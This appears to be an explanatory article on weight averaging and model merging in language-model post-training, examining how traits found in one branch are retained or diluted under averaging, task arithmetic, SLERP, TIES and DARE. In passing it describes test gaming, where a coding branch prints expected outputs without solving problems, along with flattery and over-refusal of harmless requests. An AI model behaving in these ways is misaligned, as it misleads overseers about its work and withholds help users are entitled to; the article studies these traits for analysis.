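# Weight averaging and model merging in post-training: what happens to unintended traits

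## Post-training branches, checkpoints and dispositions

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into a single network of the same size, most simply by averaging each weight across the networks. Developers of large language models do this at several points in training, because a merge takes minutes while a training run takes days, and because the merged model often scores better than any of its sources. They usually evaluate the merged model on mathematics, coding and similar skills. Trained models also have unintended habits, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests, and a merge combines whatever in the weights produces those habits too. If only one source model has such a habit, the merged model may keep it, show a weaker form of it, or behave in a way that none of its sources did.

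### Weights and the stages of training

A language model consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a numerical measure of the model's error on a batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training.

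Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code and scientific papers. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The resulting base model has most of the finished model's knowledge but little of an assistant's consistent manner.

Post-training shapes how a model responds and sharpens particular skills. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it replies learned from about 2.3 million answers, most of them written by other language models. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt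 to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The Olmo team used 200,000 pairs, taking the better answer from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse from a related model with 0.6 billion. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics the scorer compares the result with a reference answer, for code it runs test cases, and for open-ended chat another language model acts as judge.

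### Why one base model has many branches

A developer can run these stages more than once. A branch is a model trained separately from a starting point that it shares with the other models in a merge. One base model can quickly lead to many branches. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 7-billion-weight checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family, all descended from one base model. Three are successive stages of the reasoning version, and three are stages of a version that answers directly. Another six went straight from the base model into reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

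Some branches exist because nobody can calculate the best settings in advance. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues trained four copies in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes and training does not alter. Two runs with the same hyperparameters still end at different weights if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the order of the training examples.

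Developers train other branches to test the effects of different data. The Olmo team took a basic mix of 100,000 reasoning examples and trained separate models on that mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one further category. Adding examples of precise instruction following raised the score on a test of that skill from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Some of that drop may be noise, but it shows how a branch trained to test one change can differ from other branches in ways the developer did not intend.

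Specialists are the third source. The K2 Team trained five branches of its largest model by reinforcement learning, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention (withholding an answer where one is not warranted). According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), developers train specialists separately because reinforcement learning on many domains at once suffers from sparse reward signals and from interference between the domains. The developer must then combine the specialists into one model. Merging takes the fewest resources because it needs no further data or training, though a developer can also train one model on the domains in sequence or have the specialists teach a single student. *Replay, Don't Resample* describes merging's performance as often suboptimal, while the K2 Team reports that its merge kept most of each specialist's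 gains.

### Dispositions, and how one branch acquires them

A disposition, or trait, is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a class of situations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word "propensity" for much the same thing and give a formal account of how it differs from a capability. More capability never hurts. The standard model of test results gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(c − b)), where c is the level of capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. For a propensity at level p the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

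σ(a(p − l)) · σ(a(u − p)), up to a scaling factor.

The product is high only when p is between the lower limit l and the upper limit u. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model may choose the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one the certain $10, though both can calculate the expected values.

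Developers choose what to merge by benchmark scores, which mostly track capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, finds that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity. A merge could therefore leave every skill score unchanged and still change how the model behaves. Instructions can also change a disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3. Merging acts on the part of a disposition that is stored in the weights, so a fair comparison between a branch and a merged model has to use the same prompt for both.

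Flattery is a familiar unintended trait. If a human or model judge scores agreeable answers slightly higher than frank ones, training pushes the branch to agree with users and praise weak work. A sibling branch scored only on its mathematical results is not trained under this pressure.

Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, can come from the data mix. Safety prompts made up about 4% of the fine-tuning set for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model. In the team's separate trial of safety data, the share could have been as high as half. A branch trained on that much safety data, or a specialist rewarded for abstaining, might learn to decline too readily while the other models being merged do not.

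Test gaming is most likely to develop in a coding branch, since a branch trained on chat has no test cases to game. If the reward depends on passing test cases, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. Once the model happens to write such a program, reinforcement learning makes it do so more often.

These routes are plausible mechanisms, not accounts of what happened to a particular model, but developers do describe unintended traits in their own models. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and added a short corrective stage to suppress them. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out training answers that mentioned other developers or in which the model claimed an identity other than Olmo. Without such a filter, a branch that imitates another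 company's model can learn to introduce itself as that model. A trait is "shared" if every branch in a merge has it and "lone" if only one branch does.

### The arithmetic of a merge

Write θ₀ for the whole list of weights at the common starting point and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the branches. The merged model is their weighted average,

θ = Σ αᵢθᵢ,

where, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, set out, the coefficients αᵢ add up to 1. The coefficient of the branch that carries the trait of interest is the mixing weight α. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced a second way of looking at the same operation. They subtract the starting point from a branch and name the difference its task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. Since the coefficients sum to 1, replacing each θᵢ by θ₀ + τᵢ turns the average into

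θ = θ₀ + Σ αᵢτᵢ.

A merge thus adds a fraction of each branch's weight changes to the shared starting checkpoint. A two-weight model is enough to show the consequences.

| Model | First weight | Second weight | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point θ₀ | 2.0 | 5.0 | none |
| Branch A | 2.6 | 5.2 | (+0.6, +0.2) |
| Branch B | 1.8 | 6.0 | (−0.2, +1.0) |
| Merge with α = 0.5 for A | 2.2 | 5.6 | (+0.2, +0.6) |
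| Merge with α = 0.25 for A | 2.0 | 5.8 | (0.0, +0.8) |

If a trait appears only in branch A and depends on the first weight, the equal merge keeps only a third of the change behind it, because averaging halves the +0.6 and branch B moves the weight in the opposite direction. At α = 0.25, the first weight returns to its starting value. A plain average of five specialists scales each task vector to a fifth of its length. Ilharco and colleagues avoid this automatic shrinking by adding the task vectors and multiplying the sum by a factor tuned on held-out data. With a factor of 1, both branches contribute their full changes, and the two-weight example ends at (2.4, 6.2).

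The same paper shows that a task vector, which is a direction in weight space, can correspond to a disposition. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on highly toxic online comments raised the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled copy of the resulting task vector from the original model brought the share down to 0.8%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 4.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed between 16.4 and 16.9 throughout, so general skill hardly changed. The experiment covers only one trait, which the researchers instilled on purpose, and it tested subtraction rather than averaging.

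### Checkpoints, siblings and specialists

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) sorts merging methods into five families according to what they merge. Three of them account for most merging in language-model training, and they differ greatly in how likely a trait is to arise in only one of the merged models.

Averaging the checkpoints of one run combines models that are nearly the same. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pretraining, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the later ones. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), on an image generator, explains that neighbouring checkpoints late in training fluctuate on benchmarks although their overall ability is comparable, so a developer who picks one may keep a bias peculiar to that step. Averaging suppresses these temporary deviations and preserves what the checkpoints have in common. By the same reasoning,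 averaging does not dilute a habit that the run acquired before the first of the averaged checkpoints, because they all share it.

Sibling runs train on the same task from the same starting point, but with different hyperparameters or seeds. The Olmo team merged two such runs, trained with different learning rates, into the final fine-tuned checkpoint of its reasoning model. At an earlier stage, two parallel runs of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, and their merge scored 69.7. Siblings trained on the same data will tend to share any traits the data instils, so a trait that appears in only one of them has to come from its hyperparameters or from chance.

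The main study of siblings, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), used 72 copies of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, each fine-tuned on the ImageNet photograph collection. The average of all 72 classified 79.97% of ImageNet pictures correctly, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. On five collections of unfamiliar kinds of picture, however, the average scored 51.45% against that model's 47.83%. The paper's preferred method, the "greedy soup", adds models to the average from best to worst, keeping each one only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. It reached 81.03% on ImageNet. This filter removes branches that hurt accuracy, but it would let through a branch with an unwanted disposition that did not lower accuracy.

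Merging specialists for different tasks combines the branches that differ most, so it offers the most opportunities for traits that only one branch has. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding the task vectors of two image classifiers kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate specialists' accuracy. With all eight of their tasks in one model, the best result was 91.2%. Those figures measure wanted skills, which the researchers knew to look for. The K2 Team evaluated its merged model and then used a final round of supervised fine-tuning to close the gaps it found, so the released model reflects that extra training as well as the merge. A single pipeline may also use more than one of these operations. *MergeMix* (2026) merges specialists to search for a good data mix and averages the 16 best checkpoints to obtain the final model.

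### From optimisation theory to routine use

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the averaging of an optimiser's successive positions to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues revived the method for deep networks as stochastic weight averaging in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They kept the learning rate high or cycled it so that training moved among good solutions, then averaged the points it visited. In 2022, model soups extended averaging from one run to many. This worked because when models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, the models on the line between them usually perform well too, a property known as linear connectivity. Task arithmetic, first posted in December 2022 and published in 2023, extended merging to models trained for different tasks. Language-model developers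 then adopted merging, including Meta with Llama 3 in 2024, as did amateurs. Crisostomi estimates that merges account for roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. By 2026, averaging was also being used to track training progress. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints during pretraining to measure the model's quality more steadily.

Most of this work measured accuracy or loss, so it leaves open what happens to a trait found in only one branch. As a first guess, if behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, and the other branches did not change the weights concerned, a trait from a branch with a mixing weight of 0.5 would have a retention of 50%, meaning that it would show half as strongly in the merged model as in its original branch. Neither condition can be relied on, since branch B in the example above partly cancelled what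 branch A had learned, and a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, if a tendency to flatter is halved, users will see no reduction if half the original push is still enough to change the model's choice of words, but the tendency will seem to have gone if the full push was needed.

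## Why averaged weights can give a working model

If two networks learn the same task from different random starting weights, averaging their weights usually produces a model that cannot do the task. But averaging models trained further from the same language model often produces one that works about as well as they do. The way networks arrange their internal parts explains this difference and gives a first prediction of how much a merge dilutes a trait.

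### Hidden units have no fixed order

A network's hidden units compute intermediate values between its input and output. Training doesn't assign jobs to particular units in advance. A toy network with two hidden units shows why this matters. It has to return its input x unchanged. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an output weight and adds the two products.

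| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network B is network A with its two units swapped, so both give the right answer for every x. Averaging their weights pairs each unit with the one that has the opposite effect, so every weight averages to zero.

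Hidden units can also be reordered in large models without changing the output. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, and the layer's outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. The shuffle lowered the similarity between the layer's weights and those of the instruction-tuned version from 1.000 to 0.002, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

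Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, also allow other changes to their weights that leave what the model computes exactly the same. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes reordering the attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and rotating the coordinates in which the layers pass values to one another. In both cases, the neighbouring weights must be changed to match.

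### Loss barriers and linear connectivity

Researchers measure how badly an average fails by evaluating models at several points on the straight line between two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on that line exceeds what the two ends would suggest:

max over α of L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. If both ends have about the same loss, one can subtract their plain average instead, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, do. Two models have linear connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. The highest point usually lies near the middle of the line, which is where an equal merge would be.

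Language-model loss is measured in nats. A rise of d nats divides the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by e^d. Li and Shen measured the barriers between separately trained copies of Pythia, a family of open research models, and found 9.89 nats at 14 million weights. At 1 billion weights the barrier was 4.60 nats, which makes the correct token about a hundred times less probable.

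Reordering one network's units to match the other's can lower the barrier without changing what either network does. According to Kiss and colleagues, this was first shown to work only in networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Reordering does little for transformers. In Li and Shen's tests, matching by weight similarity left the barrier of the 1-billion-weight Pythia pair at 4.75 nats. When they also optimised rotations and similar transformations to reduce the loss along the line between the models, the barrier fell to 0.23. Because this alignment didn't change either model's function, much of the original barrier came from mismatched internal coordinates. The method left a significantly higher barrier for a pair of 7-billion-weight OLMo models, so it does not yet work equally well for every model family.

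### How a common starting point helps

Branches of a shared base model do not need their units aligned before averaging, as long as they keep the base model's arrangement. If a unit in the base model responds to negation, it probably still does so in each branch after a moderate amount of further training, so averaging combines units that have the same role. Linear connectivity usually appears in two settings, shared early training and explicit alignment, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026).

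The shared stretch of training can be short. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues. The researchers train an image classifier for k passes through its data, copy it, and then train the copies separately. The average loss on the line between the finished copies falls as k grows, and k can be small compared with the full length of training.

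A common ancestor does not guarantee that averaging will work. Wang measured the loss on Wikipedia text at 11 points along the line between each base model and its post-trained version. In four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, there was no barrier. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, whose post-training had changed the weights more, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats. The rise was largest, at 6.7 to 7.8 nats, between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its coding and mathematics versions, which started from the Qwen base but went through a long second round of pretraining on specialised text. Averaging usually seems to work after ordinary post-training, but it can fail after heavy continued pretraining. Each line runs from a branch back to its base, so these results do not directly test averaging between two branches.

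### From averaged weights to averaged outputs

Linear connectivity guarantees only that the models on the line have a low loss. If the weight changes are small, a stronger statement follows. Let f(θ) stand for the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token after a certain text. For a small task vector τ, the logits change almost in proportion to the weights:

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jτ,

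where J lists how sensitive each logit is to each weight at the starting point. Inserting the merged task vector gives

f(θ₀ + Σαᵢτᵢ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Σαᵢ Jτᵢ ≈ Σαᵢ f(θᵢ).

The last step works because the coefficients αᵢ add up to 1. So the merged model's logits are approximately the weighted average of the logits each branch would produce if run separately.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that mixing logits yields a geometric average of the branches' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, rather than an arithmetic average. Such a mixture can make a response likely even if every branch gives it a low probability. The paper argues that this cannot happen, which is true of its own example but not in general. Suppose that branch A gives reply X a probability of 97.99%, reply Y 0.01% and reply Z 2%, while branch B has the figures for X and Y the other way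 round. In an equal mixture, X and Y each get a score of √(0.9799 × 0.0001), about 0.0099, and Z keeps its 0.02. After rescaling, Z has a probability of about 50%, because each branch gives the other's most likely reply a much lower probability than it gives Z. A merged model can thus do something that neither branch often does, even if the linear approximation is perfect.

### An illustrative trait

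The same arithmetic shows how a lone trait fades. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model without the trait shows some behaviour, such as praising a weak essay, in 1.8% of cases, and a branch with the trait shows it in 95%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, turn these rates into −4 and +3. If the behaviour depends on one choice between two replies, the log-odds are a difference of two logits, so a merge averages them:

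merged log-odds = α × 3 + (1 − α) × (−4) = −4 + 7α.

| Branches in the merge | Log-odds | Rate of the behaviour | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait in one branch, α = 0.75 | +1.25 | 78% | 82% |
| Trait in one branch, α = 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 40% |
| Trait in one branch, α = 0.25 | −2.25 | about 10% | 10% |
| Trait in both branches | +3 | 95% | 100% |

The rate of a behaviour need not change in proportion to α. In this example, α = 0.25 leaves a tenth of the original rate, and α = 0.75 leaves more than four-fifths. The rate climbs fastest around α = 0.57, where the log-odds cross zero. A trait that both branches have does not fade, because averaging log-odds of +3 and +3 gives +3.

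The outcome also depends on how strongly the branch holds the trait, which may not be visible in its behaviour. A branch with log-odds of +4 shows the behaviour in 98% of cases and a branch with +10 in more than 99.9%, a difference most tests could not detect. After an equal merge with a model with log-odds of −4, the merged model shows the behaviour in 50% of cases if the branch was at +4 and 95% if it was at +10.

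A trait with a low rate per answer can still show up often in use. At about 10% per answer, a user who gives the merged model 20 independent occasions for the behaviour has a roughly 87% chance of seeing it at least once. Only experiments that vary α can show where real traits lie on such a curve.

### Where the linear approximation breaks

The approximation's leading error grows with the square of the distance between the branches. For two branches, this error in the merged logits is proportional to α(1 − α) times the squared distance, so it is largest for an equal merge. Song and Zheng give a related bound on the merged model's loss, which tightens as the branches get closer.

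Direct measurements support the approximation for small changes. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) compared predicted and actual logit changes in Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 factual prompts. The prediction held for step sizes up to 0.01 and failed at 0.1. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors between about 0.0007 and 0.018 for four models with 7 to 34 billion weights on two narrow tasks. Neither result covers a full post-training run with many thousands of steps. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that much theoretical work has assumed that fine-tuning stays close to the linear range.

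Some branches merge well even though they are probably too far apart for the first-order argument to be safe. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) merged two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. The distance between them was 7.9% of the length of the direct model's weight vector, compared with about 0.6% for two earlier successful merges. Deleting a random half of the weight differences and doubling the rest would leave the average output of a linear network unchanged, but it destroyed nearly all of these models' language ability. The two models were still linearly connected, in that no point on the straight line between them collapsed.

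Lan and colleagues found ranges along that line where a small change in the mixing weight caused a large shift in accuracy and answer length. *OckBench* (2025), which mixed the same two models, reports that stable reasoning starts when the reasoning model's share is 0.6. An S-shaped curve like the one in the example would produce such a jump. Lan and colleagues propose another explanation, that a merged model resembles an intermediate checkpoint on the way from the direct model to the reasoning one.

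This argument applies to one token after a fixed text. In a long answer, once the merged model chooses a different word, every later choice follows a different text. If a behaviour needs two successive choices like the one in the example, its rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, in the branch and 0.38 × 0.38, or 14%, in the equal merge. The merge then retains about 16% of the branch's rate, compared with 40% for a single choice.

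### Barriers between different ways of solving a task

Two studies found that a barrier can be a sign that models reach their answers differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. All the copies were trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. They had the same pretrained weights and training data, and differed only in the random seed, which also set the starting weights of the final classification layer.

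A model can do well on MNLI by answering yes whenever the two sentences contain the same words. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". The HANS dataset contains sentence pairs that expose such shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on its word-overlap pairs and measured the ordinary MNLI loss along the straight lines between their weights. Models within each group connected well, but loss barriers separated the two groups.

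The researchers then grouped all 100 models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair, without using HANS. Twelve models formed a separate cluster. Their mean accuracy on MNLI was only slightly lower than the larger cluster's (83.9% against 84.4%), but they scored much lower on the word-overlap pairs (9.6% against 30.1%). Longer training did not reliably remove the shortcut. In a parallel experiment with 100 models that detect duplicate questions, models deep inside a cluster moved further into it as training continued.

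Loss on the word-overlap pairs was markedly lower partway along the line between two shortcut models than at either end, although accuracy did not consistently improve. So averaging can weaken a trait that both branches share, whereas in the simple example a shared trait stays at full strength.

The clusters do not always appear. Among 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, all the substantial barriers involved a single outlier, which generalised better than the rest. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed barriers of similar size without clear clusters. Training the final layer first and then the whole network nearly removed the clusters in BERT. Where the straight line between two models crossed a barrier, a curved path could avoid it, so the models were not in isolated regions.

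The shortcut in that study arose by chance from the random seed. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) planted one deliberately. They added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to small photographs from ten classes, placing it so that its position indicated the class. They trained some image classifiers on pictures with boxes and others on pictures without them. The study treats two models as using the same mechanisms if both are unaffected by the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the photograph behind it. The researchers found a barrier on the straight line between a model that relied on the box and a model trained without boxes, even after they reordered the hidden units, but a curved path without a barrier did connect the two models.

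From these results and a proof for a simplified network, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must rely on different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected, even after allowing for reordering. They applied this idea to removing the shortcut. They took classifiers that had seen the box in 60% of their training pictures and fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without boxes, either in the ordinary way with a small learning rate or with an added term that pushed the model across a barrier.

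| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning across a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Without a box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Informative box, random photograph | 90.1% | 8.75% |

The two models' accuracy on clean pictures differs by less than two percentage points. But when the photograph shows something other than what the box indicates, the ordinary model still follows the box, while the other model does so at close to the 10% rate expected from guessing. In related experiments, models fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates mostly stayed linearly connected to their starting point and kept its shortcut. A habit already in the common starting point can therefore survive clean training in every branch, so the models can all share it before they are merged.

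### Branches that score alike but behave differently

Current language models show fewer barriers than the BERT study might suggest. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with six objectives on one set of mathematical solutions. Five of the resulting models scored between 87.3% and 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Two runs of one objective with different seeds changed the weights in largely different directions (cosine similarity 0.07 to 0.36), yet there was no barrier between them. One of the other objectives, offline GRPO, weights each solution by how its reward compares with others for the same problem. The line from the supervised fine-tuning model to the offline GRPO model also had no barriers.

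The paper reports a barrier for the sixth objective, DPO (a form of preference optimisation), but the evidence for it is weak. The loss rises from 3.82 through 7.06 to 8.64, which is the loss of the DPO branch itself. The metric scores a bare final answer placed directly after the question, so it penalises a branch that writes long solutions first. The DPO branch was the most accurate of the six, at 93.5%.

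*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained with two quite different methods: evolution strategies, which try random weight changes and move towards those that score well, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other across all the tested mixtures of their weights.

If two branches differ in disposition, a barrier between them would be useful evidence of a hidden difference, and a developer would notice it because it would ruin the merge. The absence of a barrier is much less informative. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms, but not that its absence implies similar ones. They note that models with different mechanisms can sometimes be linearly connected, mainly when the mechanisms are similarly complex. The two Qwen3 versions that Lan and colleagues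 merged have opposite habits, yet the models interpolated between them remained usable.

The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Wang used Wikipedia text, and Nikolich and colleagues used answers to mathematics problems. If one branch flatters users and another does not, both can predict such text equally well, and the loss along the line between their weights will stay flat regardless of how much the merged model flatters. Good benchmark scores for the merged model then show that the merge worked, but they are consistent with every retention figure in the illustrative table.

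Lubana and colleagues also define a stricter kind of connectivity, which requires the loss to stay low on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. For flattery, the altered input could be an essay with an added remark that the user is proud of it. Comparing the model's evaluations of the essay with and without the remark, in each branch and at several values of α, would show how much of the trait the merge keeps.

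## Merging rules and what each does to a trait found in one branch

Plain averaging dilutes a skill that only one specialist model has, so since 2022 researchers have designed other merging rules to limit the loss. These rules use only the models' weights, so they can't distinguish a wanted skill found in one model from an unwanted habit found in one model.

To compare the rules, suppose four branches share a starting point. One parameter (a single weight of the network) has increased by 0.008 in the branch with the trait and hasn't changed in the other three. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a parameter by no more than 0.002, so 0.008 is a large change.

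### Averages and sums

With equal mixing weights, the linear average of n branches is

θ = θ₀ + (1/n) Σ τᵢ.

In the example, averaging raises the parameter by (0.008 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.002, a quarter of the original change. If all four branches had raised it by 0.008, the increase would have stayed at 0.008.

Task arithmetic uses its tuned factor, λ, in place of 1/n:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σ τᵢ.

With λ = 1, the lone change keeps its full 0.008. But a change of 0.008 that all four branches made becomes 0.032, so a shared trait could be stronger in the merged model than in any branch. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, argue that developers keep λ close to 1/n for this reason, which dilutes lone changes again. When there is no held-out data for tuning, the usual recommendation is λ = 0.4. This makes the lone change 0.0032 and the shared one 0.0128,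 and no other single value of λ would keep both at their original size.

### SLERP

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, combines two vectors along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the task vectors of branches A and B, and both have the same length, then

τ = [sin(αΩ)/sin Ω] τ_A + [sin((1 − α)Ω)/sin Ω] τ_B.

For an equal merge, α = 0.5 and both coefficients are sin(Ω/2)/sin Ω. Since sin Ω = 2 sin(Ω/2) cos(Ω/2), this simplifies to

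1 / (2 cos(Ω/2)).

When two task vectors are orthogonal (Ω = 90°), each gets a coefficient of 1/√2, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 under averaging. The merged vector is as long as each original (0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1), whereas averaging produces a vector only 71% as long. Real task vectors can come close to this case. Nikolich and colleagues compared two training seeds and found cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.36, for which the formula gives coefficients between 0.68 and 0.61.

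SLERP merges two vectors at a time. A developer with four mutually orthogonal branches could merge them in pairs and then merge the two results, which multiplies each task vector by 0.71 twice. The lone change in the example would end at 0.004, twice what averaging leaves. If two branches have otherwise unrelated task vectors, SLERP also enlarges the changes they share, so a parameter that both raised by 0.008 ends about 0.011 higher.

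The gain disappears if the developer applies SLERP to the full weights. Branches of one base model share nearly all of their weight vector, so the angle between them is tiny, and for small angles sin x is almost equal to x. The coefficients then become α and 1 − α, as in a linear average. Even the unusually distant pair of Qwen3 models that Lan and colleagues merged, whose weights differed by 7.9% of their length, are only about 4.5° apart. At that angle, an equal SLERP merge gives each model a coefficient of 0.5004, compared with 0.5 in a linear average. SLERP's effect on a trait found in one branch can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the developer interpolated the task vectors or the full weights.

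### TIES

Averaging can shrink an important change because the other branches barely moved the parameter or because they moved it the opposite way. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, propose a rule that deals with both cases. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the rule has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector. The k% of entries with the largest absolute values stay, and the rest become zero. The default is k = 20. Write τ̂ᵢ for the trimmed vector.
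2. Elect a sign for each parameter j: sⱼ = sgn(Σᵢ τ̂ᵢⱼ). The direction with the larger total movement wins.
3. Average only the entries that have the elected sign. If Aⱼ is the set of branches with such an entry, then τⱼ = (1/|Aⱼ|) Σ τ̂ᵢⱼ, summed over the branches in Aⱼ.

The merged model is θ₀ + λτ, with λ = 1 by default. If trimming keeps the change of 0.008, the average leaves out the other three entries because they are zero, so it equals the full 0.008. If trimming removes the change, the parameter returns to its starting value, whereas plain averaging would have kept part of the change.

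Whether trimming keeps a parameter change depends on what else the branch changed. Yuan and colleagues examined three agents that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-weight model. The coding agent had changed 3.2% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, the tool-use agent 46.2% and the long-document memory agent 54.3%. Trimming to the top 20% would keep all of the coding agent's changes and discard more than half of the memory agent's. Trimming is therefore more likely to remove a medium-sized change that carries a trait when the branch changed many parameters.

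The sign vote can also reverse a lone change. Suppose the other three branches had each lowered the parameter by 0.003 and all four entries survived trimming. The sum is 0.008 − 0.009 = −0.001, so TIES chooses the negative sign, discards the 0.008 and lowers the merged parameter by 0.003. Averaging would have left it almost unchanged.

Yadav and colleagues tested trimming on eleven fine-tuned models and found that keeping only the largest 20% of the changes gave about the same average performance as keeping them all. They also found sign conflicts even when merging two models, and more as they added others. After tuning on held-out data, TIES reached an average score of 76.9 on the language model T5-large, compared with 73.3 for task arithmetic and 88.8 for the separate fine-tuned models. With default settings on the smaller T5-base, TIES scored 69.7 and task arithmetic scored 73.2. All of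 these scores measure performance on the tasks the branches were trained for.

### DARE

Yu and colleagues' rule, DARE (drop and rescale), thins out each task vector before another rule combines them. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p:

τ̃ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ) τᵢⱼ / (1 − p), where mᵢⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

With p = 0.9, DARE has a 10% chance of turning the change of 0.008 into 0.08 and a 90% chance of setting it to zero. Averaging over the four branches then gives either 0.02 or zero. The mean is 0.002, the same as with plain averaging, so on average DARE does not reduce the dilution. Yuan and colleagues point out that its rescaling compensates for the dropped entries but not for the division by the number of branches.

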